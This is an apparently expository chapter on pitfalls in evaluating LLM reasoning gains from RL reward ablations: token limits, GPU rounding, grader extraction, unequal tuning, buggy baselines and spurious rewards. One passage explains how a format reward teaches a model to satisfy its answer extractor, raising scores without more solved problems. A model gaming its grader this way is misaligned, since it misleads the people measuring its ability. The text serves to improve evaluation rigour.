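Evaluators cap the number of tokens in a response, and a model that reaches the cap stops before giving its final answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Lower limits reduced scores, and the size of the drop depended on the model and the benchmark. The papers they surveyed allowed from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens on AIME.

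A length reward changes how many answers reach the cap. Suppose 5% of answers are unfinished with a length reward and 15% with the outcome reward alone, and 60% of finished answers are correct in both arms. The scores are then 0.95 × 60 = 57% and 0.85 × 60 = 51%. On MATH500, this six-point gain is above the 4.4 points that Wang's rule requires for significance with one run per arm.

Whether the gain would survive a higher limit depends on how many of the unfinished answers would have turned out correct:

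| Unfinished answers that would have been correct | Length-reward arm | Outcome-only arm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 51.0% | 6.0 points |
| 30% | 58.5% | 55.5% | 3.0 points |
| 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 points |

The direct solution is to raise the token limit until few answers reach it. Comparing accuracy only on finished answers doesn't solve the problem, because the two models finish different sets of questions. If the outcome-only model runs out of tokens mainly on hard questions, its finished answers cover easier ones, so equal accuracy on finished answers would mean it is the weaker model.

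The same mechanism can hide a real improvement. If a step-level reward makes a model check its work and write longer answers, a low length limit will cut off more of them and could erase the measured gain.

A gain under a tight token limit can still be useful, because a user who pays for at most 4,000 tokens benefits from a model that finishes within them. Such a gain supports the claim that the reward improves accuracy within 4,000 tokens, which is narrower than the claim that it improves reasoning.

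### Software, hardware and rounding

Evaluation programs differ in their default templates, text-generation engines and methods of extracting answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two of them, lighteval and evalchemy, on AIME 2024 with three runs per model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy.

The second result is 20 correct answers against 16, out of 90 each. The paper reports elsewhere that S1.1-7B's scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, so this difference is about 1.7 standard errors. That is fairly weak evidence that the software matters this much, but using one program for both arms takes no extra work.

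Hardware affects scores through rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

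In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested greedy decoding, which many researchers treat as free of randomness, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of answers processed together). In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups, which is about the most that independent answers to 30 questions could produce. In the 32-bit format FP32, it was zero. A single greedy evaluation in BF16 can therefore be as noisy as a single sampled run.

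Answer length also varied greatly across set-ups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens for the same AIME question. If the questions vary independently, the mean length over 30 questions has a standard deviation of about 1,700 tokens. The mean lengths of two arms with one greedy run each would then have to differ by about 4,600 tokens to be significant, so a length reward that seems to shorten answers by 2,000 tokens in such a test may not have shortened them at all.

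Yuan and colleagues link the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel GPU threads. Thinking Machines disputes that explanation, since repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gave identical results. The order changes with the batch size, which on a shared server depends on how many other requests arrive. Even on one machine, two arms that produce answers of different lengths may run at different batch sizes, because short answers leave the batch sooner.

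Under random sampling, averaging over many runs seems to remove most of the variation between set-ups. Yuan and colleagues compared averages across six set-ups for the same 7-billion-parameter model in BF16. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.4 for averages of 64. They attribute the spread largely to numerical precision. But Hochlehnert and colleagues list a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of this model, which alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.6 for averages of 16 runs and 0.8 for averages of 64. Rounding may mostly cause the model to draw different answers from the same distribution, in which case it adds little to ordinary prediction noise.

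A difference in number format between the arms is easier to avoid. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on identical hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 19% of one model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Total scores can still be similar because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. At that rate, with 500 questions and changes equally likely in either direction, the difference between the same model's two scores would have a standard error of √(0.19/500), or 1.9 points.

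### How the grader finds the answer

A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a format reward can train a model to suit its grader. One function searches the text for a boxed answer or a phrase such as "final answer:". The correctness reward compares the extracted answer with the reference solution character by character, so 0.5 does not match 1/2. The format reward gives 0.3 whenever the same function finds any answer, plus 0.2 if the text contains "Step" or "Therefore". A model trained on these rewards learns to write answers that this function can find. If the evaluation also uses the function, the score can rise without the model solving any more problems.

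Suppose two arms each solve half of the questions. The grader can parse 98% of the answers from the arm with a format reward and 90% of those from the other, and it marks the rest wrong. If unparseable answers are as likely to be correct as parseable ones, the arms score 49% and 45%, a four-point difference due entirely to formatting.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a tolerant extractor that recognises equivalent expressions, to avoid crediting such gains. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) includes a penalty for missing or misplaced tags in its training reward, but its evaluation accepts several ways of marking the answer and otherwise ignores the format.

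A strict extractor can also cause a false null by making the outcome reward depend on format. A correct answer gets no reward unless the extractor can parse it, so the outcome-only model also learns the required format. *InftyThink+* (2026) leaves out a separate format reward because its method must parse each round of reasoning to build the next prompt, so a badly formed output already loses the task reward.

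*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a reward of 0.1 for correct tags and scores correctness only if the tags are right. Without the 0.1, a correct answer's reward would still depend on its tags, so ablating that bonus would measure the effect of adding it to a reward that already depends on format.

A reward that looks outcome-only can also include a format term. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 otherwise, so a wrong answer scores half a point more if it is boxed. This reward also penalises length, because a response that reaches the token limit before its box gets −1. An arm trained this way can't serve as an outcome-only baseline.

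Format can account for most of the improvement early in training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compares a correctness reward with one that checks only the format. Models trained with the two rewards scored almost the same for the first 15 steps, and the paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in those steps to format. The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps. An ablation that stops at step 15 could therefore find no difference between rewards even if the models' scores later diverge widely.

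Answer format doesn't explain every difference between rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question with either a correctness or a format reward. The model trained with the correctness reward scored 7.4 points higher on MATH500 and 5.8 points higher on average across benchmarks. Both models boxed their answers at similar rates, so format can't easily explain the gap.

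Training with a format-only reward is a useful control for any reward that might raise scores by changing how answers are laid out. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) includes this control to test a reward for the model's own confidence. The confidence reward generally did better than the format reward, but in some cases it did the same or slightly worse.

For some tasks, correct formatting is part of the ability. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that a format reward consistently improved models that answer questions with a search engine, particularly base models, which often don't follow instructions well enough to call the search engine correctly. A more tolerant grader would not remove that gain, because a model that can't issue a valid search gets no results.

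### One setting for both arms, or the best for each

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top_p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. Using one setting for every model can handicap those that work best at another, so the comparison would partly measure how well the setting suits each model. Sun and colleagues want researchers to rerun baselines under identical conditions and report stable performance instead of peak scores. However, they used each publisher's recommended temperature and top_p where available, which is closer to choosing settings for each model.

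Tuning favours the arm that is tuned more. For example, a researcher might try eleven temperatures with ten runs each when temperature has no effect. If each average has a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of the eleven will be about 2.4 points too high on average. If the researcher tunes only the auxiliary arm, this error will look like a gain from the auxiliary reward. If the researcher tunes both arms over the same values, the two errors cancel on average but make the difference noisier.

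Picking the best setting can also make the gain from training look smaller, as when *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports the base model's accuracy with the better of two prompts.

A fixed setting favours the arm the researchers had in mind when they chose that setting. If they developed the auxiliary reward while evaluating at T = 1 and 4,096 tokens, they may have kept the version that suited those values.

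The arms of an ablation share a starting model and training prompt, so using the same fixed settings for both seems the better choice. Hochlehnert and colleagues' advice makes most sense for models from different laboratories, which may need different templates and temperatures. Researchers can use the temperature recommended for the starting model, choose a token limit that few answers reach, and fix both before seeing any results. Anyone who wants to compare the arms at their best settings should tune each arm over the same values, using questions that are not in the final evaluation.

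### Checks on the saved answers

If researchers save the full text of every answer, they can rescore it with a second, more tolerant extractor without running the model again. A gain that shrinks under the tolerant extractor came at least partly from answer format. But tolerant extractors also make mistakes. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which studies how much of RLVR's gain outside its training domain comes from answer format, describes an extra step in the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code. When the reference answer is a letter from A to E and the extractor returns something else, the code reads a letter from the text. This recovers an answer such as "so it must be (B)", but it could also pick up a letter that the model mentioned in passing. Reading the answers on which the two extractors disagree usually shows which one is wrong.

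Reporting the share of unfinished and unparsed answers for each arm lets readers calculate how much of a gain those answers could explain at most. Suppose the outcome-only arm trails by three points, and 1% of its answers are unfinished or unparsed. Even if all of those were correct, the gap would still be two points. In the earlier example, the gap was six points and 15% of the outcome-only answers were unfinished, so the unfinished answers could explain all of it. Researchers can then let the model continue only those answers from where they stopped, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole evaluation.

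Repeating the comparison at a second temperature requires generating new answers. If the auxiliary arm leads at 0.6 and trails at 1, the reward has no general advantage in accuracy, and the temperature has to be stated with any claim. Smaller changes are hard to interpret. If the accuracy gap between the arms has a standard error of 1.5 points at each temperature, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 2.1, so a lead of four points at one temperature and one point at the other is compatible with no change.

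## Giving the outcome-only baseline a fair score

In papers about rewards, "baseline" can mean either of two models. One is the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. The other is the outcome-only arm of the ablation. A gain over the starting model mixes the effect of ordinary training with the effect of the added reward:

auxiliary arm − starting model = (outcome-only arm − starting model) + (auxiliary arm − outcome-only arm)

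If the starting model scores 50%, the outcome-only model 70%, and the model trained with the auxiliary reward as well 72%, a paper that leaves out the outcome-only model can report a gain of 22 points, of which the auxiliary reward contributed two. If a poor prompt lowered the starting model's score by 15 points, the real gain over it is seven points, and the auxiliary reward still contributed two. But if the outcome-only model was trained with a poor learning rate, and a better one would have brought it to 72%, the auxiliary reward contributed nothing.

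The starting model has not been trained on the evaluation's answer format, so bad prompts and strict parsing lower its score most. The outcome-only arm's score is more often too low because researchers tuned the arm too little, trained it for too few steps or copied the score from an earlier paper.

### Starting scores in seven papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, some of which reported gains from random rewards, a single training question or the model's own confidence. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in the official release of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, or in the standardised tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores than these sources,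 and in quite a few cases even the trained model scored below the starting score from these sources.

The table uses MATH500 results from two of the seven papers. The first three rows come from *Spurious Rewards*, which tested rewards with little or no relation to correctness, and the last comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

| Model and reward | Reported start | Standardised start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standardised start |
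|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers | about 49% | 64.3% | about 78% | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random | about 49% | 64.3% | about 70% | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, format only | about 49% | 64.3% | about 65% | 16.4 | about 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training question | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column has a weakness, because it shows the difference between scores from two different evaluation set-ups. If the standardised set-up would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would stand. Checking this requires testing both models in the same set-up, which outsiders could not do without the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release the weights and the individual answers.

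The standardised tests also include other models trained from the same two starting points. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12 to 15 points on MATH500, and one version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 22. Those figures are close to the corrected gains for the correct-answer reward and for the single training question. So the corrected gains for these two rows, roughly half of what the papers reported, look about right.

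The standardised scores are also open to question. Prabhu co-wrote both the review and the standardised tests, although *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* also report about 64% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller model's 51.7% has a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs, while independent sampling on 500 questions would produce at most 2.2. Something else must have varied between those runs, and the average could easily be off by three points.

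Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which show the model some worked examples before the question, while many of the papers tested their trained models zero-shot, without examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing the two is not fully fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. That seems right for claims about new abilities. To measure the narrower question of what training changed, the model needs the same kind of prompt and the same questions before and after training. Qwen's official 55.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model is for the full MATH test set, so it should not be compared with a MATH500 score.

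The review points to answer formats, parsing, temperature and token limits as causes. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarises the individual cases at second hand. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the starting model reportedly failed to follow the required answer format on GSM8K, but scored above the trained model with boxed answers. In *VeriFree*, the suspected fault was a temperature of 0, which Qwen's documentation advises against for the models tested. These explanations are mostly inferences from published settings, and only rerunning the evaluations could confirm them.

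*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes two more ways to underrate a starting model. Researchers may give it a smaller evaluation budget than the trained model. Training may also turn abstentions into confident answers, which can raise the trained model's score but not lower it if the benchmark doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

### The standardised re-evaluation

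Hochlehnert and colleagues tested published models on rented machines with the same GPU type and evaluation software. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three times on MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. They tuned the decoding settings for each model, used its proper chat template, and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. The table gives the main results, with standard deviations across runs.

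| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
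| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 76.9 ± 1.8 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 12 to 15 points on MATH500 when it started from the base model, but at most three when it started from the distilled model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that training from base models produced consistent, significant gains, while only DeepScaleR improved robustly on the distilled model. This is probably because the distilled model already reasons at length and formats its answers properly, so training has less to fix.

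They also conclude that Qwen's instruction tuning beats reinforcement learning from a base model, with Open Reasoner Zero as the one exception, but their numbers are more mixed. LIMR and Oat-Zero beat the instruction-tuned model by 12 to 15 points on AIME 2024. Open Reasoner Zero, which they describe as ahead on every benchmark, trails its instruction-tuned counterpart on MinervaMath, 31.6% to 34.9%.

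None of these comparisons includes a matched outcome-only arm. The trained models differ in data, training length and much else besides the reward, so the table shows how far each recipe moved its starting model but not how the rewards rank.

### Whether STILL-3 improved on its starting model

STILL-3 scores 6.0 points above DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, yet Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement. One of their charts places the gains of several trained models inside the range of the starting model's scores and treats this as a sign that they do not significantly outperform it. That range describes single runs. The 6.0 points are a difference between two ten-run averages, which are far more stable:

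standard error of the gap = √(4.8²/10 + 5.5²/10) = 2.3 points

The gap is 2.6 standard errors. With only ten runs per model, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so STILL-3 is very probably the better model on these 30 questions.

Overlapping standard deviations are not evidence against a real gap between the two models. The bands here overlap, running from 23.9 to 33.5 and from 29.2 to 40.2. With a thousand runs per model, they would be about as wide and still overlap, but the standard error of the gap would be about 0.2 points.

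The verdict changes if the claim is about contest questions in general, because data noise then counts too. The method used earlier gives about 6.7 points of data noise for each model, part of which cancels in a paired comparison.

| Noise included | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction noise only | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Plus data noise, correlation 0.95 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Plus data noise, correlation 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
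| Plus data noise, correlation 0.75 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Plus data noise, unpaired | 9.8 | 0.6 |

The gap is significant only if the correlation is above about 0.95. A correlation that high is plausible because STILL-3 began as a copy of the other model, and anyone could estimate it from the model outputs that Hochlehnert and colleagues released. However, STILL-3 is one of nine trained models compared with this starting point, which makes a single gap of this size less surprising. The other benchmarks offer only mild support, with differences between −0.5 and +1.7 points. "No significant improvement" is therefore a reasonable conclusion about mathematical ability in general, although the overlap of the scores does not justify it.

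DeepScaleR does better on the same test. At a correlation of 0.9, its gains of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025 are each slightly more than two standard errors, and together they are fairly strong evidence of improvement.

### The drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

RL-trained models score lower on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as evidence that they overfit to familiar benchmarks. But the starting models also score lower on this newer contest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B loses 6.4 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B loses 12.0. Two models produced by supervised training, OpenR1 and OpenThinker2, lose 12 to 13. A fair test of overfitting would check whether the gain over the starting model shrinks on the newer contest.

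| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Shrinkage | Standard error of shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 7.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

Even with standard errors that include only prediction noise, none of the four models built on the distilled model shows clear shrinkage. The paper names II-Thought and FastCuRL as cases of overfitting, but these results are not enough to establish that. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is 2.3 standard errors above zero.

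LIMR and Oat-Zero look different, since their gains disappear almost entirely. With data noise included at a correlation of 0.9, LIMR's shrinkage is still about 2.5 standard errors, while Oat-Zero's falls to 1.6. Overfitting could explain this, or the 2025 questions may have been too hard for this base model, leaving fewer problems on which training could make a difference.

The evidence that the supervised models generalise is stronger than it appears from their raw scores. OpenThinker, for example, scores 18.2 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the first contest and 18.7 points higher in the second.

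### Software faults in a supervised baseline

Careful evaluation doesn't help if the baseline's training was faulty. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced a series of published gains for mixed-policy methods to faults in baseline training. Mixed-policy methods combine imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage. The standard alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the worked solutions, followed by a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

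The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the adjustments computed from each one) and then updates the model once. DeepSpeed can also keep the optimiser, the part that applies the update, in ordinary computer memory instead of on the GPU. In that mode, after a change made in September 2024, DeepSpeed passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser and gave no error message. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the data in each batch would have no effect on the model.

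The smaller fault was in how a training program called OpenRLHF averaged the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, which gave short answers too much weight. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with a loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with a loss of 1, the correct mean per token is 1.1, but the faulty calculation gives 1.5.

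Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults one at a time on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained each version with three seeds. They also trained the baseline with the settings from SRFT, one of the mixed-policy papers.

| Supervised baseline | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss calculation fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
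| Separate training program (verl) | 53.8 ± 0.1 |
| SRFT settings: learning rate a tenth as high, doubled batch size, linear schedule | 48.3 ± 0.2 |

Fixing both faults added 5.7 points, about 12 standard errors given the variation between seeds, and scores rose on all six benchmarks. The agreement with verl is good evidence that the repaired version is correct. Fixing the loss calculation after the optimiser added 0.6 points, which is too small a gain to be sure of with three seeds.

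The SRFT settings lower the baseline's score by 5.5 points, even without a software fault. SRFT's method averages 55.9 on these benchmarks, so its lead over the supervised baseline falls from 7.6 points to 2.1 when the baseline uses better settings.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser fault lowered only the baseline scores. One of the papers, *Prefix-RFT*, took its supervised baseline scores from an earlier paper, *LUFFY*, so the fault affected its comparison too. A reward ablation can have the same problem when its outcome-only score comes from another paper or program. If both arms run through the same code, a fault will usually lower both scores, though it may lower one more than the other.

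With the faults fixed, the two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. Most of the mixed-policy scores come from the original papers, so this comparison also mixes results from different evaluation set-ups. When Limozin and colleagues retrained LUFFY with one seed, it averaged 46.3 instead of the published 50.1. That 3.8-point drop is as large as the pipeline's lead over SRFT, though it suggests that their set-up isn't unusually generous. They also acknowledge that adding a mixed-policy stage to a properly trained supervised model might help, which none of the papers tried.

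In their training curves, the average response shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during the reinforcement learning stage, which used rewards from a program that checks answers. Comparing a length-rewarded model only with its starting model would therefore attribute to the length reward shortening that ordinary training can produce.

### Recipes that suit some models and not others

Even an outcome-only arm without faults depends on many algorithm settings, and the literature disagrees about most of them. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collects examples. GRPO normalises rewards within the answers to one question, while REINFORCE++ normalises them across the whole batch. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a step that *Dr. GRPO* recommends leaving out. In the loss, GRPO gives every response equal weight, while DAPO gives every token equal weight. Liu, Liu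 and colleagues suspect that these papers disagree because they used different models, data and starting points.

To compare the options directly, they trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in one framework. They used both base and aligned versions (the aligned ones had already been through further training) and drew on easy, medium and hard training problems. Many of the answers depended on the model or the data:

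| Setting | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the standard deviation | Easy problems | Little difference on hard problems |
| Equal weight for every token | Base models | Aligned models, where equal weight per response usually did better |
| Higher upper limit on probability increases | Aligned models | Base models, where it sometimes did harm |
| Ignoring responses that hit the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Little benefit at 20,000 |

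Among the values tested, the best upper limit also differed by model size, at 0.32 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

On easy problems the rewards soon become nearly identical, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces huge updates that destabilise training. An auxiliary reward changes the spread of the rewards, so it could appear to help by stabilising training when removing the division would have stabilised the outcome-only recipe just as well. Adding an outcome-only arm that skips the division would test this.

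These rankings are also uncertain, because the published configuration lists only one seed and one learning rate. The shaded bands around the curves show how much each curve fluctuates, not how much repeated training runs would differ. Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined two of the better settings into a method called Lite PPO, which outperformed both GRPO and DAPO. But they had picked those settings on the same base models and benchmarks, which gave Lite PPO a tuning advantage. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain such divergent findings by how well a model's existing abilities match the task.

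A default recipe isn't neutral in a reward ablation. If researchers developed the recipe with the auxiliary reward on and then turned it off for the comparison, the outcome-only arm runs with settings that nobody chose for it.

### What equal tuning requires

An auxiliary reward adds at least one setting, its weight, so the arm that uses it tends to get more training runs. Trying four weights at each of three learning rates takes 12 runs, while the outcome-only arm, with no weight to vary, might get three. As with temperature, the extra runs alone produce a false lead when each arm is scored by its best run. If the settings make no difference and scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, that lead averages about 0.8 points, or 1.6 if the outcome-only arm gets just one run.

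Retraining the winning setting of each arm removes this advantage, as long as the new run replaces the old one in the comparison. A wider search also has a better chance of finding settings that really are superior, and retraining doesn't remove that advantage. To match it, the outcome-only arm needs 12 trials too. It could try four values of the upper clipping limit at each of the three learning rates.

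A reasonable objection to equal tuning budgets is that a generous search for both arms would hide a real benefit if the auxiliary reward makes training less sensitive to its settings. Reporting each arm's result after 1, 3 and 12 trials would show whether the reward reduces the tuning needed or raises the score that tuning can reach.

The learning rate is worth tuning in both arms because the reward changes how many answer groups provide a reward signal at each step. If 60% of the groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, an outcome-only arm trained with GRPO gets a signal from the other 40%, while a length or step-level reward can supply one for nearly all of them. The same learning rate may then be right for one arm and too low for the other. Optimisers partly compensate by rescaling the updates, so a sweep is needed to find out whether the arms need different rates. Three values about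 a factor of three apart, such as 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, are a sensible start. If the best one is at the edge of the range, the search should continue past it.

A low learning rate can also make learning from a reward seem slow. Limozin and colleagues, starting from a strong supervised model, raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and came within 1.4 points of their 500-step result after 50 steps. If an outcome-only arm lags at step 100, the cause may be a low learning rate rather than the reward.

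Two arms trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. If a second model that scores reasoning steps adds 30% to the compute of each training step, 500 steps with it use as much compute as 650 without. Comparing both arms at step 500 shows the reward's effect over the same number of steps. Judging whether the reward is worth the extra compute requires comparing that result with the outcome-only arm at step 650. With a length reward, the outcome-only arm may instead need fewer steps to match compute, because its longer answers take more compute to generate. Limozin and colleagues report that their 50-step pipeline used 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training, compared with 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT, another mixed-policy method. Similar figures for both arms of a reward ablation, including tuning runs, would let readers see which arm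 got more compute.

Running twelve trials per arm takes a lot of compute, so researchers may prefer to tune a smaller model and use the same settings on the full-size one. Those settings may not transfer, since the best clipping value for Qwen3 changed between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Shorter runs on the full-size model avoid that problem but favour settings that learn quickly. Researchers should use the same shortcut for both arms.

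## Choosing models and test questions that can show a reward effect

Fair tuning and careful evaluation can show that a model scores higher after training, but not that the reward caused the gain, because some models improve almost as much when the reward carries no information about the answers.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. One was the usual reward for correct answers. Another gave 1 to any response containing a boxed expression, and a third gave 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. For a fourth, they picked training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

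| Reward | Gain on MATH500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The gains for format and correct answers differ from those given earlier because the review by Chandak and colleagues used an older abstract. The ranking of the uninformative rewards changed during training. At step 150, the format-only model scored 71.4% and the random-reward model 65.0%, but by step 300 the random-reward model was ahead.

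On such a model, the gain over the untrained model is the wrong measure of an auxiliary reward's effect, since random rewards alone can produce a gain of 21.4 points.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards the majority answer on unlabelled test questions and one that trains on a single question. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the other models.

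### How random rewards can raise a score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code explains part of the gain. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 49.4%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for each type of answer, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

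The question-level results support the same conclusion. After 150 steps of training with random rewards, the model had switched from words to code on 142 questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. Those questions account for 64 of the net gain of 78 correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly on the questions where the model used code both before and after training.

The habit can also be triggered without training. Forcing the model to begin each answer by announcing a Python solution raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

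Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so it is less clear why they would strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which is GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Outside that range, clipping blocks updates that would move the probability further away but not those that would bring it back, so the average push is downwards above 1.2 and upwards below 0.8.

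Clipping favours tokens that were already likely. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper clipping limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit acts on it and the average push is up. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, and the pushes roughly cancel.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the role of the algorithm by giving random rewards to 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models under four training methods. Two methods, RLoo and REBEL, stay close to the true gradient of the expected reward, which is zero when rewards are random. With these methods, scores stayed flat under random rewards and rose only when correct answers were rewarded. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed scores considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one training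 seed and made it worse with another.

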